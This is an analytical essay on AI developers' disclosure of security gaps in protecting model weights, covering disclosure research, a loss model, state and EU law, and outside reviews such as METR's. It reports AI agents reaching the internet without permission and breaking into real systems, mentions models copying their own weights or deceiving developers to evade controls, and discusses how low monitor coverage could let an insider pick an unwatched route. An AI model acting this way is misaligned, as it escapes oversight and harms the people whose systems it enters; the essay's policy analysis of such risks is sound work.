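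Disclosure helps an attacker who didn't know about a gap and is able to exploit it. Leading state services often already know about a gap because they have the resources to find it themselves. As Shostack + Friends Blog wrote in a reply to Swire, information about flaws also circulates in restricted and underground markets. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* discusses how governments decide whether to reveal the unpatched flaws they hold or keep them for their own use.

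When Anthropic says that its ASL-3 protections don't cover states that specifically target it, those states learn very little. A roadmap date or a named missing control could help them more, because even the best intelligence services can run only a few top-priority operations and have to choose their targets.

Amateurs usually don't meet the second condition. A hobbyist who reads that Larkfield has no hardware limit on outgoing data still has no way into the building or the network. Publishing gaps probably helps mid-level attackers most, meaning criminal groups and smaller state-backed teams that could exploit an opening but lack the resources to search for it.

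Some evidence that publishing gaps helps attackers comes from Bilge and Dumitras (2013). In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, they searched records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security products and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before the public knew about them. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and for 15 of the 18 flaws, they had reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. Secrecy had not protected victims from the few attackers who knew about the flaws, but it had kept almost all others from using them.

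Somebody had already found all of those 18 flaws, so the study can't show how often disclosure alerts a skilled attacker to a weakness they would otherwise have missed. A state service could be such an attacker if it learned of Larkfield's missing insider programme from Larkfield's website.

### What happened when people published software flaws

Researchers have studied the disclosure of software flaws for more than 20 years. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) concluded in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that disclosure leads software companies to release patches sooner.

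The size of that effect is less certain. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyzed their data and found that publicly known flaws took longer to fix in the raw figures, perhaps because people tended to report the most serious ones privately. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it estimated that patches took 35% longer when only the company knew about the flaw, or 63% longer in a later version. For severe flaws, the difference was only about 13%.

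But the blog appears to have read its results backwards. In the type of model it used, a positive value for private reports means patches arrive sooner, and the average value was positive. The model also explained little of the variation in repair times. It would be unwise to rely on the 35% figure or to assume that publicity speeds up the most urgent repairs.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used 14 decoy computers that had no legitimate users, so any attempt to exploit them was an attack. They tracked 328 flaws over nine weeks spread across 2002 and 2003, and attackers exploited 44 of them. Publishing a flaw that had no patch added about 0.74 attacks per computer per day by one method, and 0.11 by another that controlled for more differences.

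Patches also gave attackers information. On average, the first attack came 40 days after a flaw was published without a patch, but 16 days after when a patch was published with it. Attackers could study the patch to find the flaw, then target computers that didn't have the patch yet. An AI developer repairing its own systems doesn't have to wait for customers to install a patch, so once it has fixed every copy of a weakness, it can report the repair with much less risk than a software company can.

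The decoys couldn't capture attacks aimed at a particular organisation or attacks by its own employees, which are the attacks AI developers most need to stop.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares attacks on flaws announced to everyone at once with attacks on flaws first reported to a limited group. The researchers analysed 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to their article for LSE Business Review. Announcing a flaw to everyone made attacks start sooner and spread to more firms, but the attacks also ended sooner, and the total number was about the same. The researchers infer that defenders reacted faster too.

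Full disclosure did more harm when people were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overworked security staff. A developer that publishes its weaknesses during a crisis may run the same risk.

The amount of detail published also matters. A study by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute examined 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, releasing working attack code before a patch gave criminals a critical head start and didn't make companies treat the fix as more urgent.

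All these studies predate capable AI. PentesterLab (2026), a company that trains security testers, argues that AI has made it far easier to turn small pieces of public information into a working attack, though it thinks AI has helped defenders more overall. If it is right about attackers, a hint that was harmless in 2015 may no longer be.

### A simple model of expected loss

The trade-off comes down to whether disclosure shortens a gap by enough to make up for the extra attacks. Let the expected loss from a gap be

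*L* = *r* × *t* × *D*

where *r* is the rate of successful attacks, *t* is how long the gap stays open and *D* is the damage from each success. If disclosure raises the attack rate by a share *a* and shortens the time by a share *b*, the new loss is the old one multiplied by (1 + *a*)(1 − *b*). Disclosure reduces the loss only if that product is below 1.

Suppose Larkfield has a gap that will stay open for ten months, with a 1% chance each month of a theft that would cause $500 million in damage. Its expected loss is $50 million. If disclosure shortens the gap by 30% but raises the attack rate by 20%, the expected loss falls to $42 million (1.2 × 0.7 × $50 million). If the attack rate rises by 50% instead, the expected loss rises to $52.5 million (1.5 × 0.7 × $50 million). With the same 30% reduction in time, the expected loss stays at $50 million if the attack rate rises by about 43%.

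Mitra and Ransbotham's result would be close to break-even in this model, because the number of attacks, which is the rate multiplied by the time, hardly changed. But they counted attempts, and some attempts do far more damage than others.

The answer also depends on who is attacking. Suppose that state services account for 80% of Larkfield's expected loss and increase their attacks by only 5% after disclosure, while criminals account for the other 20% and double theirs. Without faster repair, the expected loss would be 0.8 × 1.05 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.24 times as high as before disclosure. Repairing the gap 30% faster would lower that to about 0.87 times, so disclosure would still reduce the expected loss. If criminals accounted for 80% of the loss instead, it would rise to about 1.27 times its original level, even with the faster repair.

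No such figures exist for any real AI developer, and the model leaves out several things that could change the result:

- **Some gaps can't close faster.** If a repair depends on a new building or a new kind of chip, *b* may be close to zero, and any increase in attacks makes disclosure a loss.
- **Attackers may react before the company does.** They can start the day after an announcement, while the company may need weeks to hire people. One early theft can make the rest of the repair irrelevant.
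- **Other people benefit.** A government may decide to help with SL5 data centres because it has read that companies can't build them alone. The model counts only the developer's losses from one gap.
- **Companies may stop looking.** If managers know they will have to publish every weakness, they may prefer not to search for them.

The missing benefits are greatest for broad statements, from which governments and customers can learn how well a model is protected, while the missing drawbacks are greatest for precise statements.

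### How much detail is safe

Some ways of disclosing a gap are therefore much riskier than others. The table lists them from safest to most dangerous.

| What the developer publishes | Example | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| An overall level | Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders and states that target it | Little that a capable attacker couldn't guess |
| A class of work under way | Anthropic is working on data centre and platform security, due by 1 July 2027 | A rough idea of where defences are immature, and for how long |
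| A named missing control | OpenAI hadn't extended monitoring to every run in which a model used tools | A way to avoid detection, once inside |
| An unrepaired flaw | Larkfield names the server that accepts an old password | A way in |

The first two kinds are usually worth publishing. A state intelligence service could conclude from Anthropic's doubts in May about isolated networks that the company's weights would stay on connected systems for at least another year. But the service probably assumed this already, because RAND had said publicly in 2024 that commercial models have to be online. Lawmakers deciding whether to pay for isolated facilities could learn more from Anthropic's doubts than the service could.

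Publishing a gap's subject together with a date is riskier. When Anthropic named physical data centre security in October and left the deadline at July 2027, it told attackers where to look and roughly how long the gap might last. It didn't say which sites or controls were weak, and anyone could guess that a company moving into its own data centres still had work to do there. Anthropic could reduce the risk further by giving the deadline as a quarter rather than an exact day, but readers would then find it harder to spot a small delay.

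OpenAI's 18 August admission about monitoring is a harder case, because the company was still closing the gap it described. An intruder inside OpenAI's systems could have looked for the unmonitored runs. But OpenAI didn't identify those runs, and it needed to explain why it had missed what its models were doing in July.

Anthropic went further in August when it published the coverage of its monitors. If a monitor checks a random 25% of actions, a thief who needs to take ten of them has a 94% chance of coming under review at least once. If it checks 0.2%, the chance is 2%. The high figure might deter an insider, who could use the low one to choose a route. As with Swire's hidden camera, a company can say that it has monitors everywhere, but it should be careful about saying where their coverage is low.

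Google's Project Zero, a team that finds flaws in widely used software, is testing a kind of notice that falls between the second and third rows. The team normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. On 29 July 2025, it also began announcing that a flaw exists within about a week of reporting it to the company. Willis (2025) explained that companies often release a fix to other manufacturers long before device users receive it, and that the team hoped to shorten this delay.

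These notices are public while the flaws are still unfixed. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025), which the team keeps up to date, lists a problem in Apple's macOS Frameworks that the team reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. That gives attackers a product and a date, which is the concern behind the objection. Willis argued that the notices wouldn't help attackers because the team was withholding the technical details, according to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the change.

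Willis's argument is convincing for software but less so for a missing control. An attacker who knows only that macOS Frameworks has a flaw still has to find it in a huge amount of code, while one who knows that Larkfield has no insider-threat programme already knows what to exploit. AI developers should therefore usually wait to disclose a missing control until they have put it in place or at least added some other protection. Until then, they could publish only the number and age of their open weaknesses, as US auditors do for confidential government lists.

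### What Anthropic redacts, and who sees the rest

Anthropic says it redacts its roadmap to keep information from attackers and to protect its intellectual property. These two reasons need separate justifications. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises a 2006 article in which Swire treats the effects of disclosure on security and on competition as largely independent. A passage could help a rival without helping attackers, or the reverse. Swire also warned in 2001 that companies with market power tend to hide more about their systems than is good for society.

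An AI company's commercial and security reasons for withholding information sometimes overlap, because a valuable training method is both a trade secret and something a spy would steal. But if Anthropic removed a security project's cost from its roadmap to keep the figure from competitors, the danger from attackers wouldn't justify the removal. Readers of the roadmap can't tell which reason applies to a given passage, or how much Anthropic took out.

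In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic gave a longer list of grounds for redacting its Risk Reports: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. It said that other grounds were possible and that it would aim to keep redactions to a minimum. Of the four listed, only public safety clearly covers passages that could help a thief. A short label on each redaction in the roadmap, such as "security" or "commercial", would let readers see how often Anthropic relied on each reason while telling attackers almost nothing.

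Redaction also works only if the full text stays inside the company, and Anthropic gives the unredacted roadmap to all its full-time employees. Suppose Larkfield did the same with 2,000 staff, and each independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it during the year. The probability of at least one leak, which is all a state intelligence service would need, would be about 86%.

This is awkward for Anthropic because it says its protections don't cover sophisticated insiders. The redactions may keep the details from criminals who have nobody inside the company, but they can do little against a state that has recruited an employee. That employee may already know about many of the weaknesses, though an engineer who works on one system wouldn't normally have a company-wide list of what the others lack.

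Anthropic still has good reasons to share the roadmap widely. Departments can't work together on goals they haven't seen, and staff who have read both versions can object if the public one is misleading.

Those benefits come mainly from the goals, dates and grades. Most employees don't need a list of the controls that are still missing. Anthropic could give everyone the full goals and keep any such list for the people doing the repairs and a few who check their work. It may already do this, since the full roadmap may contain much less detail than the security team's records. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic already makes a similar distinction by promising unredacted Risk Reports to "regular-clearance staff", while the roadmap goes to every full-time employee.

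## What the law requires developers to publish about security

Anthropic can decide for itself what to remove from its roadmap because no law requires it to publish one. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have rules on what the largest AI developers must disclose about security. None requires a developer to publish a list of planned improvements with milestones, its security level, or how far it falls short of its target. The EU's rules cover some of this, but mostly in documents that only a regulator sees.

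### Which duties already apply

Only the Californian and European rules were in force in early December 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. New York's law applies from 1 January 2027, according to the official text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

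The governor of Illinois signed the state's law on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but it gives developers until 1 January 2028 to publish a safety framework and start yearly outside audits. It sets no later date for incident reports, so that duty appears to start in 2027.

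The main duties in all three states apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ calculations. These laws do not cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power, and better training methods make such models more likely. California's technology department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and each year after, whether to change the definitions.

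The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission could begin enforcing them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) from Malta's data protection office (IDPC).

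The EU AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the models that pose the greatest risks, and a voluntary code sets out the details. The European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice* page describes signing and following the code as an adequate way to show compliance. The Commission will focus on whether companies that sign follow the code, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*.

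### What developers must write, and what they may withhold

Each state requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company keeps anyone, inside or outside, from altering or moving unreleased model weights without permission. But the company doesn't have to say how capable an attacker it can stop, and the security item doesn't mention training methods. Larkfield could probably comply by describing its login rules, encryption and access limits while still at SL2.

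The table compares the state laws with the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to write about security | How the company protects unreleased weights | The same, "in detail" | The same as California | Which attackers it aims to stop, its protections, and how they meet that aim |
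| What the public gets | The framework, and a report with each new model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risk |
| What it may withhold | Trade secrets, and details that could harm its cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same | The same | From the public, commercial secrets and details that would weaken protections; from the regulator, almost nothing |
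| Updates | Yearly review; material changes public within 30 days | The same | The same | Yearly review; reports on the most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

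Readers of Anthropic's roadmap can't tell why a passage is missing. For legally required documents, the states require a company that redacts text to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the original for five years. This rule doesn't cover roadmaps that companies publish voluntarily.

The 30-day rule would also have required Anthropic to publish a justification for its May 2025 change to the ASL-3 standard, if the change was material and the standard was part of the company's legal framework. Anthropic and Stein-Perlman disagreed about how minor the change was, so they would probably have disagreed about whether it was material.

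The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in 2025 was much stronger than the current one and required reasonable cybersecurity protections. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised it for giving people recourse against companies that failed to protect the public. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires a company to describe its security and follow that description, but does not require the security to be reasonable.

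Lawmakers in both states also cut the fines by 90%. New York had planned fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California cut its fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the state legislature. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. In the EU, a company with annual revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million.

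New York's financial services department will enforce the state's law and has the power to consider requiring developers to report or publish more. It might be able to require something like a security roadmap without a new law, although developers could challenge that in court.

### Why a company might leave dates out

All three states can fine a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework. This makes the framework enforceable, but it also discourages developers from including anything they might not achieve.

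Suppose Larkfield's framework says it will have an insider-threat programme by 30 June, but the programme isn't ready until September. The attorney general could argue that Larkfield broke the law. If Larkfield had put the date in a separate, voluntary roadmap instead, missing it would only be embarrassing. A cautious lawyer will prefer to give no date at all, because then Larkfield risks nothing.

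Larkfield could avoid the problem by promising in its framework only to publish dated goals and grades for its progress on them. It could then get a bad grade without breaking its framework, as long as it published the grade. Legislators could require the same of every large developer without having to decide what SL4 or SL5 involves.

### What only the EU's regulator sees

A company that signs the EU code must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do now and may do soon. Under the code, insiders can include AI models, such as one that copies its own weights out of the company.

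The company then reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, on how its protections meet the goal. It must say how far they align with relevant standards or guidance, and the code gives RAND's 2024 study as an example. The code also lists measures such as keeping a register of every place where weights are stored and checking training data for signs of tampering. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose.

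The AI Office also gets the parts of a roadmap, in separate places:

- The company's framework describes the protections it has planned, at a high level.
- The framework estimates when the company will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now.
- Its report on each model describes the new security measures it intends to add for the versions and more advanced models it expects to develop.

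An official could combine these to estimate whether the protections will be ready before the dangerous capability arrives, as outsiders can partly do with Anthropic's public dates. But the code doesn't require a completion date for each protection. A company must also look for breaches of its own framework at least once a year and make "remediation plans" if it risks further breaches. These plans resemble the US government's lists of security weaknesses, but the code doesn't require an owner, a budget or a deadline for each repair.

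The AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its approval. It normally gets the report on a model by the time the model goes on sale, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The public gets only summaries, and only as far as they are needed to assess or reduce the risks. A company could therefore tell the AI Office that it can't stop a foreign intelligence service while telling the public only that its security is strong.

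The code's security rules don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. A thief would have little reason to steal the less capable model. But the code has no method for comparing two models when one is weaker overall but better at a particular dangerous task.

### Stolen weights may not count as an incident

In all three states, a company has to report the theft of model weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government copied Larkfield's most dangerous model but had not yet used it, Larkfield would probably have nothing to report. The state government might first learn of the theft after someone had used the model in an attack, too late to prepare for it.

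Under the EU code, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach, which explicitly includes theft of model weights and cyberattacks, within five days of learning that its model was involved. If the code covered the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's report would have been due around 25 July, five days after it linked its agents to the breach. Under the state laws, OpenAI might not have had to report the breach, because nobody was hurt. Those laws also cover models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

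New York and Illinois start the deadline at a better point than California does. California's 15 days run from when the company discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start once the company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even if nobody has drawn that conclusion. That would help in a case like OpenAI's, where one team saw warning signs in May that the security leaders didn't understand. Lawyers could still argue over whether one team's knowledge counts as the company's.

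The states exempt these reports from public records laws and will publish only anonymised totals each year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

### What compliance looks like in practice

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 as both its framework under California's law and its public summary under the EU code. The two-page security chapter includes no target dates, security level or acknowledged gaps. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI sorts models into three risk tiers, but it doesn't say which extra security controls apply to the highest tier.

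OpenAI may have been more specific in the version it gave the AI Office, because the code requires it to name the attackers it aims to stop. The public document could therefore satisfy the law but contain very little about how well OpenAI protects Astra.

The framework also applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, and only in some cases to internal ones. The company says it designed the document to meet "baseline legal requirements" and uses its *Preparedness Framework* for practices that go further.

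Similarly, in December 2025 Anthropic published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* for California's law and kept its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary policy. The roadmap dates, the recommendation of SL4 and the Risk Reports' admissions about sophisticated insiders all come from Anthropic's voluntary programme. Readers currently learn more about a developer's security gap from its voluntary publications than from those the law requires.

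### What the federal bills would add

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard, because the largest developers operate in all three states. Congress had not passed its own law by early December 2026, but its members had made three major proposals, which Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares.

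All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they go:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
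- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

These proposals would mainly give officials more power to inspect and stop models. An evaluator inside a company might see its private list of weaknesses, and that access could matter more for security than another published framework. But the liability in the SAFE AI Act would give developers a new reason to worry about what they put in writing.

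### Whether candour is a legal risk

Developers already have some reason to worry about consumer protection law. In mid-October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. The FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

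A subpoena is a demand for information and doesn't mean that either company broke the law. But the FTC can act against deceptive business practices, so it can compare a company's public claims with its internal documents, as the Securities and Exchange Commission tried to do with SolarWinds. Both companies had published a good deal about their own failures in the months before the subpoenas became public. Other developers could easily conclude that disclosing failures attracts investigators, although the incidents alone may have been reason enough for an inquiry.

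The three state laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it. The ban extends beyond legally required documents, so it could cover a false grade on a voluntary roadmap. It doesn't apply to statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

OpenAI's framework shows how hard this test can be to apply. It says that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning models run in isolation with limited ways to reach outside systems. OpenAI published this in late May, around the time some of its agents were reaching the internet without permission. Others did so in July. A prosecutor might call the statement misleading. OpenAI could reply that the isolation existed, that "by default" allows for exceptions, and that describing a control doesn't guarantee it will never fail.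 The reply seems fairly strong to me, but a more specific claim would have been harder to defend.

If Larkfield falsely claims to be at SL3, it can be fined. If it truthfully says that it is at SL2 and needs SL3, a person harmed by a stolen model could quote that admission in court as proof that Larkfield knew of the danger. If it says only that it takes a layered approach to security, it gives prosecutors and victims little to use against it.

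The usual reply is that the law can remove this penalty for disclosing security gaps. If every developer has to publish its gaps, the honest ones no longer stand out, and lawmakers can add a safe harbour that protects companies from being punished for what they disclose. Some such protections already exist. The good-faith exception protects honest mistakes, the states keep incident reports confidential, and under the EU code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

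But the state laws don't require companies to publish their security gaps. They also leave other legal claims intact and don't stop a victim from using a published gap as evidence. The reply doesn't describe how these laws work now, though it is a good argument for changing them.

A company that stays silent about a security gap also takes some legal risk, because it is easier to accuse of hiding the gap than a company that published it. Publishing the gap therefore makes a case about concealment less likely but another kind of case more likely, and the company's lawyers have to judge which is more likely.

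A safe harbour would also need limits. If Larkfield could escape all liability by announcing a weakness, it could announce every June that it has no insider-threat programme and never build one. Lawmakers could instead stop courts from treating the announcement as proof of negligence, but still let them ask whether Larkfield had taken reasonable steps to fix the problem.

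## Whether outsiders can check the claims

Lawmakers could shield companies that admit to security gaps, but someone would still have to check whether those companies had described the gaps accurately. Stein-Perlman argued in 2025 that a company can't demonstrate its security level simply by choosing to.

Suppose Larkfield has reached SL3 and wants its rival Castlemere to believe it. Having no known thefts proves little, because a firm at SL1 could have none either. Larkfield could publish the details of its defences, but that would help thieves, and Castlemere still wouldn't know whether staff followed the rules. It could also let Castlemere's engineers look around, but that would expose its research.

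To check a developer's security, an outsider needs the developer's permission to look and often its permission to publish, so the value of the check depends heavily on what the developer allows. Claims about a released model are easier to check, because any customer can try to jailbreak it and publish the result.

### Certificates and attack tests

OpenAI's governance framework cites SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification. A SOC 2 auditor tests controls that the company itself has described, and an ISO 27001 certificate confirms that a company assesses its risks, chooses controls and reviews how well they work.

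These audits can catch failures, such as former employees who can still log in, but they don't test whether the controls would stop a particular attacker. If Larkfield requires a manager to check every three months who has access to the weights, an auditor can confirm that the manager did so four times last year. The auditor wouldn't normally find out that a foreign intelligence service had recruited someone with access. An audit may also cover only the systems that serve customers and leave out the research systems that hold unreleased models.

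Simulated attacks come closer to showing whether a developer's security would stop a real one. In its 2024 plans for ASL-3, Anthropic said it would work with outside specialists and simulate attacks by insiders and through software suppliers. A failed attack is better evidence of good security when the attacking team is strong.

Suppose Larkfield hires a team that would break into an SL2 firm 60% of the time, an SL3 firm 10% of the time and an SL4 firm 5% of the time, and the team fails to break in. Someone who thought Larkfield was equally likely to be at SL2 or SL3 should now be about 69% confident that it is at SL3. But someone undecided between SL3 and SL4 should move only from 50% to 51% in favour of SL4. Five testers working for four weeks put in 20 person-weeks. The attacker that RAND's SL4 is meant to withstand has 100 specialists for a year, which is about 260 times as much work.

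The closest published examples at AI developers are tests of the systems that monitor AI agents. METR reported in its *Updates* in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it published a similar three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research also found new vulnerabilities. Both tests are good evidence that the monitoring had vulnerabilities, but neither was an attempt by a well-funded team to steal model weights.

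### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Outside reviewers can also read the full version of a report that the public sees only in part. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must arrange a full outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, which Williams and Freund call a very high bar. A report is significantly redacted if it leaves out information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that readers of only the public version can't meaningfully judge Anthropic's conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust or the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) can decide that a report meets this description.

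The policy requires a review only if both conditions hold, so Anthropic could remove all the important information about the security of its weights without needing a review if it thought no model had crossed the research threshold. The trust can still request a review, but the policy allows that review to be private.

When a review is mandatory, the terms are fairly demanding:

- Anthropic sends the report to a reviewer within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days of receipt.
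- It can withhold text from the reviewer only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Sensitivity and fear of leaks aren't sufficient reasons.
- The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also can't have close personal relationships with anyone who works there.
- The reviewer can't disclose confidential information but can otherwise publish freely, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

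Reviewers must assess the report's redactions as well as its evidence and reasoning. They say how extensive the redactions are, whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them are sound, whether it has fairly balanced those reasons against the public's interest, and whether any redacted passage bears on a disagreement. This could be very useful for security. For example, a reviewer who had seen the caveats that Anthropic withheld on six security controls in August could say whether they were trivial without revealing them.

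A reviewer who has only the report can easily miss whatever its writers missed. For instance, if Anthropic hadn't yet noticed the fault in the biological weapons filters, the full text of the February report would have done little to help a reviewer find it.

### What the published reviews covered

METR has published three reviews of sections of Anthropic's Risk Reports, and two of earlier reports about the risk that models sabotage the company's work. No other organisation appears to have published such a review.

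- The first, by METR (2025), covered a pilot sabotage report. METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. It found the redactions justified on balance.
- In March 2026 came METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on the model Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw the unredacted report and other materials, and thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly.
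- In May, METR reviewed the section of the February Risk Report on automated research. METR also drew on evidence from its previous review, including five passages missing from a public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.
- On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, covered part of the August report. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight".
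- On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered another part of the August report, this time with extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

None of the five is mainly about protecting weights from human thieves. The October review comes closest, because Anthropic describes the security of its weights in an appendix to the chapter on misalignment, among the measures that could block a misbehaving model. The reviewers saw only the report, so they could judge Anthropic's description of those controls but couldn't inspect the controls themselves.

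METR's November finding also shows why it matters who decides that a model is highly capable. Under the policy, Anthropic makes that decision. If the early warning threshold is the one that makes outside review mandatory, METR thought it plausible that the requirement already applied.

The October review had weaker terms than the policy sets for a mandatory one. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they didn't change any conclusions during Anthropic's check of the draft. Still, a favourable review is less convincing if the company could have blocked an unfavourable one.

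Gathering material for outsiders can also lead a company to find its own mistakes. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering material for METR in August found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

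### Procedural reviews and staff reports

Anthropic's policy also requires a third party to check, about once a year, whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published a roadmap and issued its Risk Reports on time. Under the policy, the review won't examine "substantive outcomes", so Anthropic could pass even if it missed every security goal. The policy also doesn't require Anthropic to publish the result.

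Anthropic's employees, who can compare the public roadmap with the full one, can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets a summary every quarter. The policy prohibits retaliation and rules out non-disparagement agreements that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

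These protections make a deliberate lie riskier for the company, but when no problem becomes public, outsiders can't tell whether nobody found one or the company dealt with it privately. Even when a report proves correct and involves a serious safety risk, Anthropic promises only to tell the board, and says it "may" tell the public.

Fewer employees may also now be able to check the Risk Reports. Since July, Anthropic has had to show the unredacted text to at least 200 employees, rather than to all regular-clearance staff. The others get a version with minimal redactions, which may hide security passages in which they could have spotted errors. Version 3.0 of the policy also called for "separate internal reviewers" of each report, whereas version 3.4 says only that Anthropic will seek internal feedback.

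### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They can look at records the company didn't select for them and question the people who run a system. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problems behind the Hugging Face breach arose during development, so tests of a finished model couldn't have caught them. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI in July might have noticed that its monitors weren't running on the cyberattack tests.

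On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive this kind of access. Anthropic has given the team's six members equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions but can require redactions.

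In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

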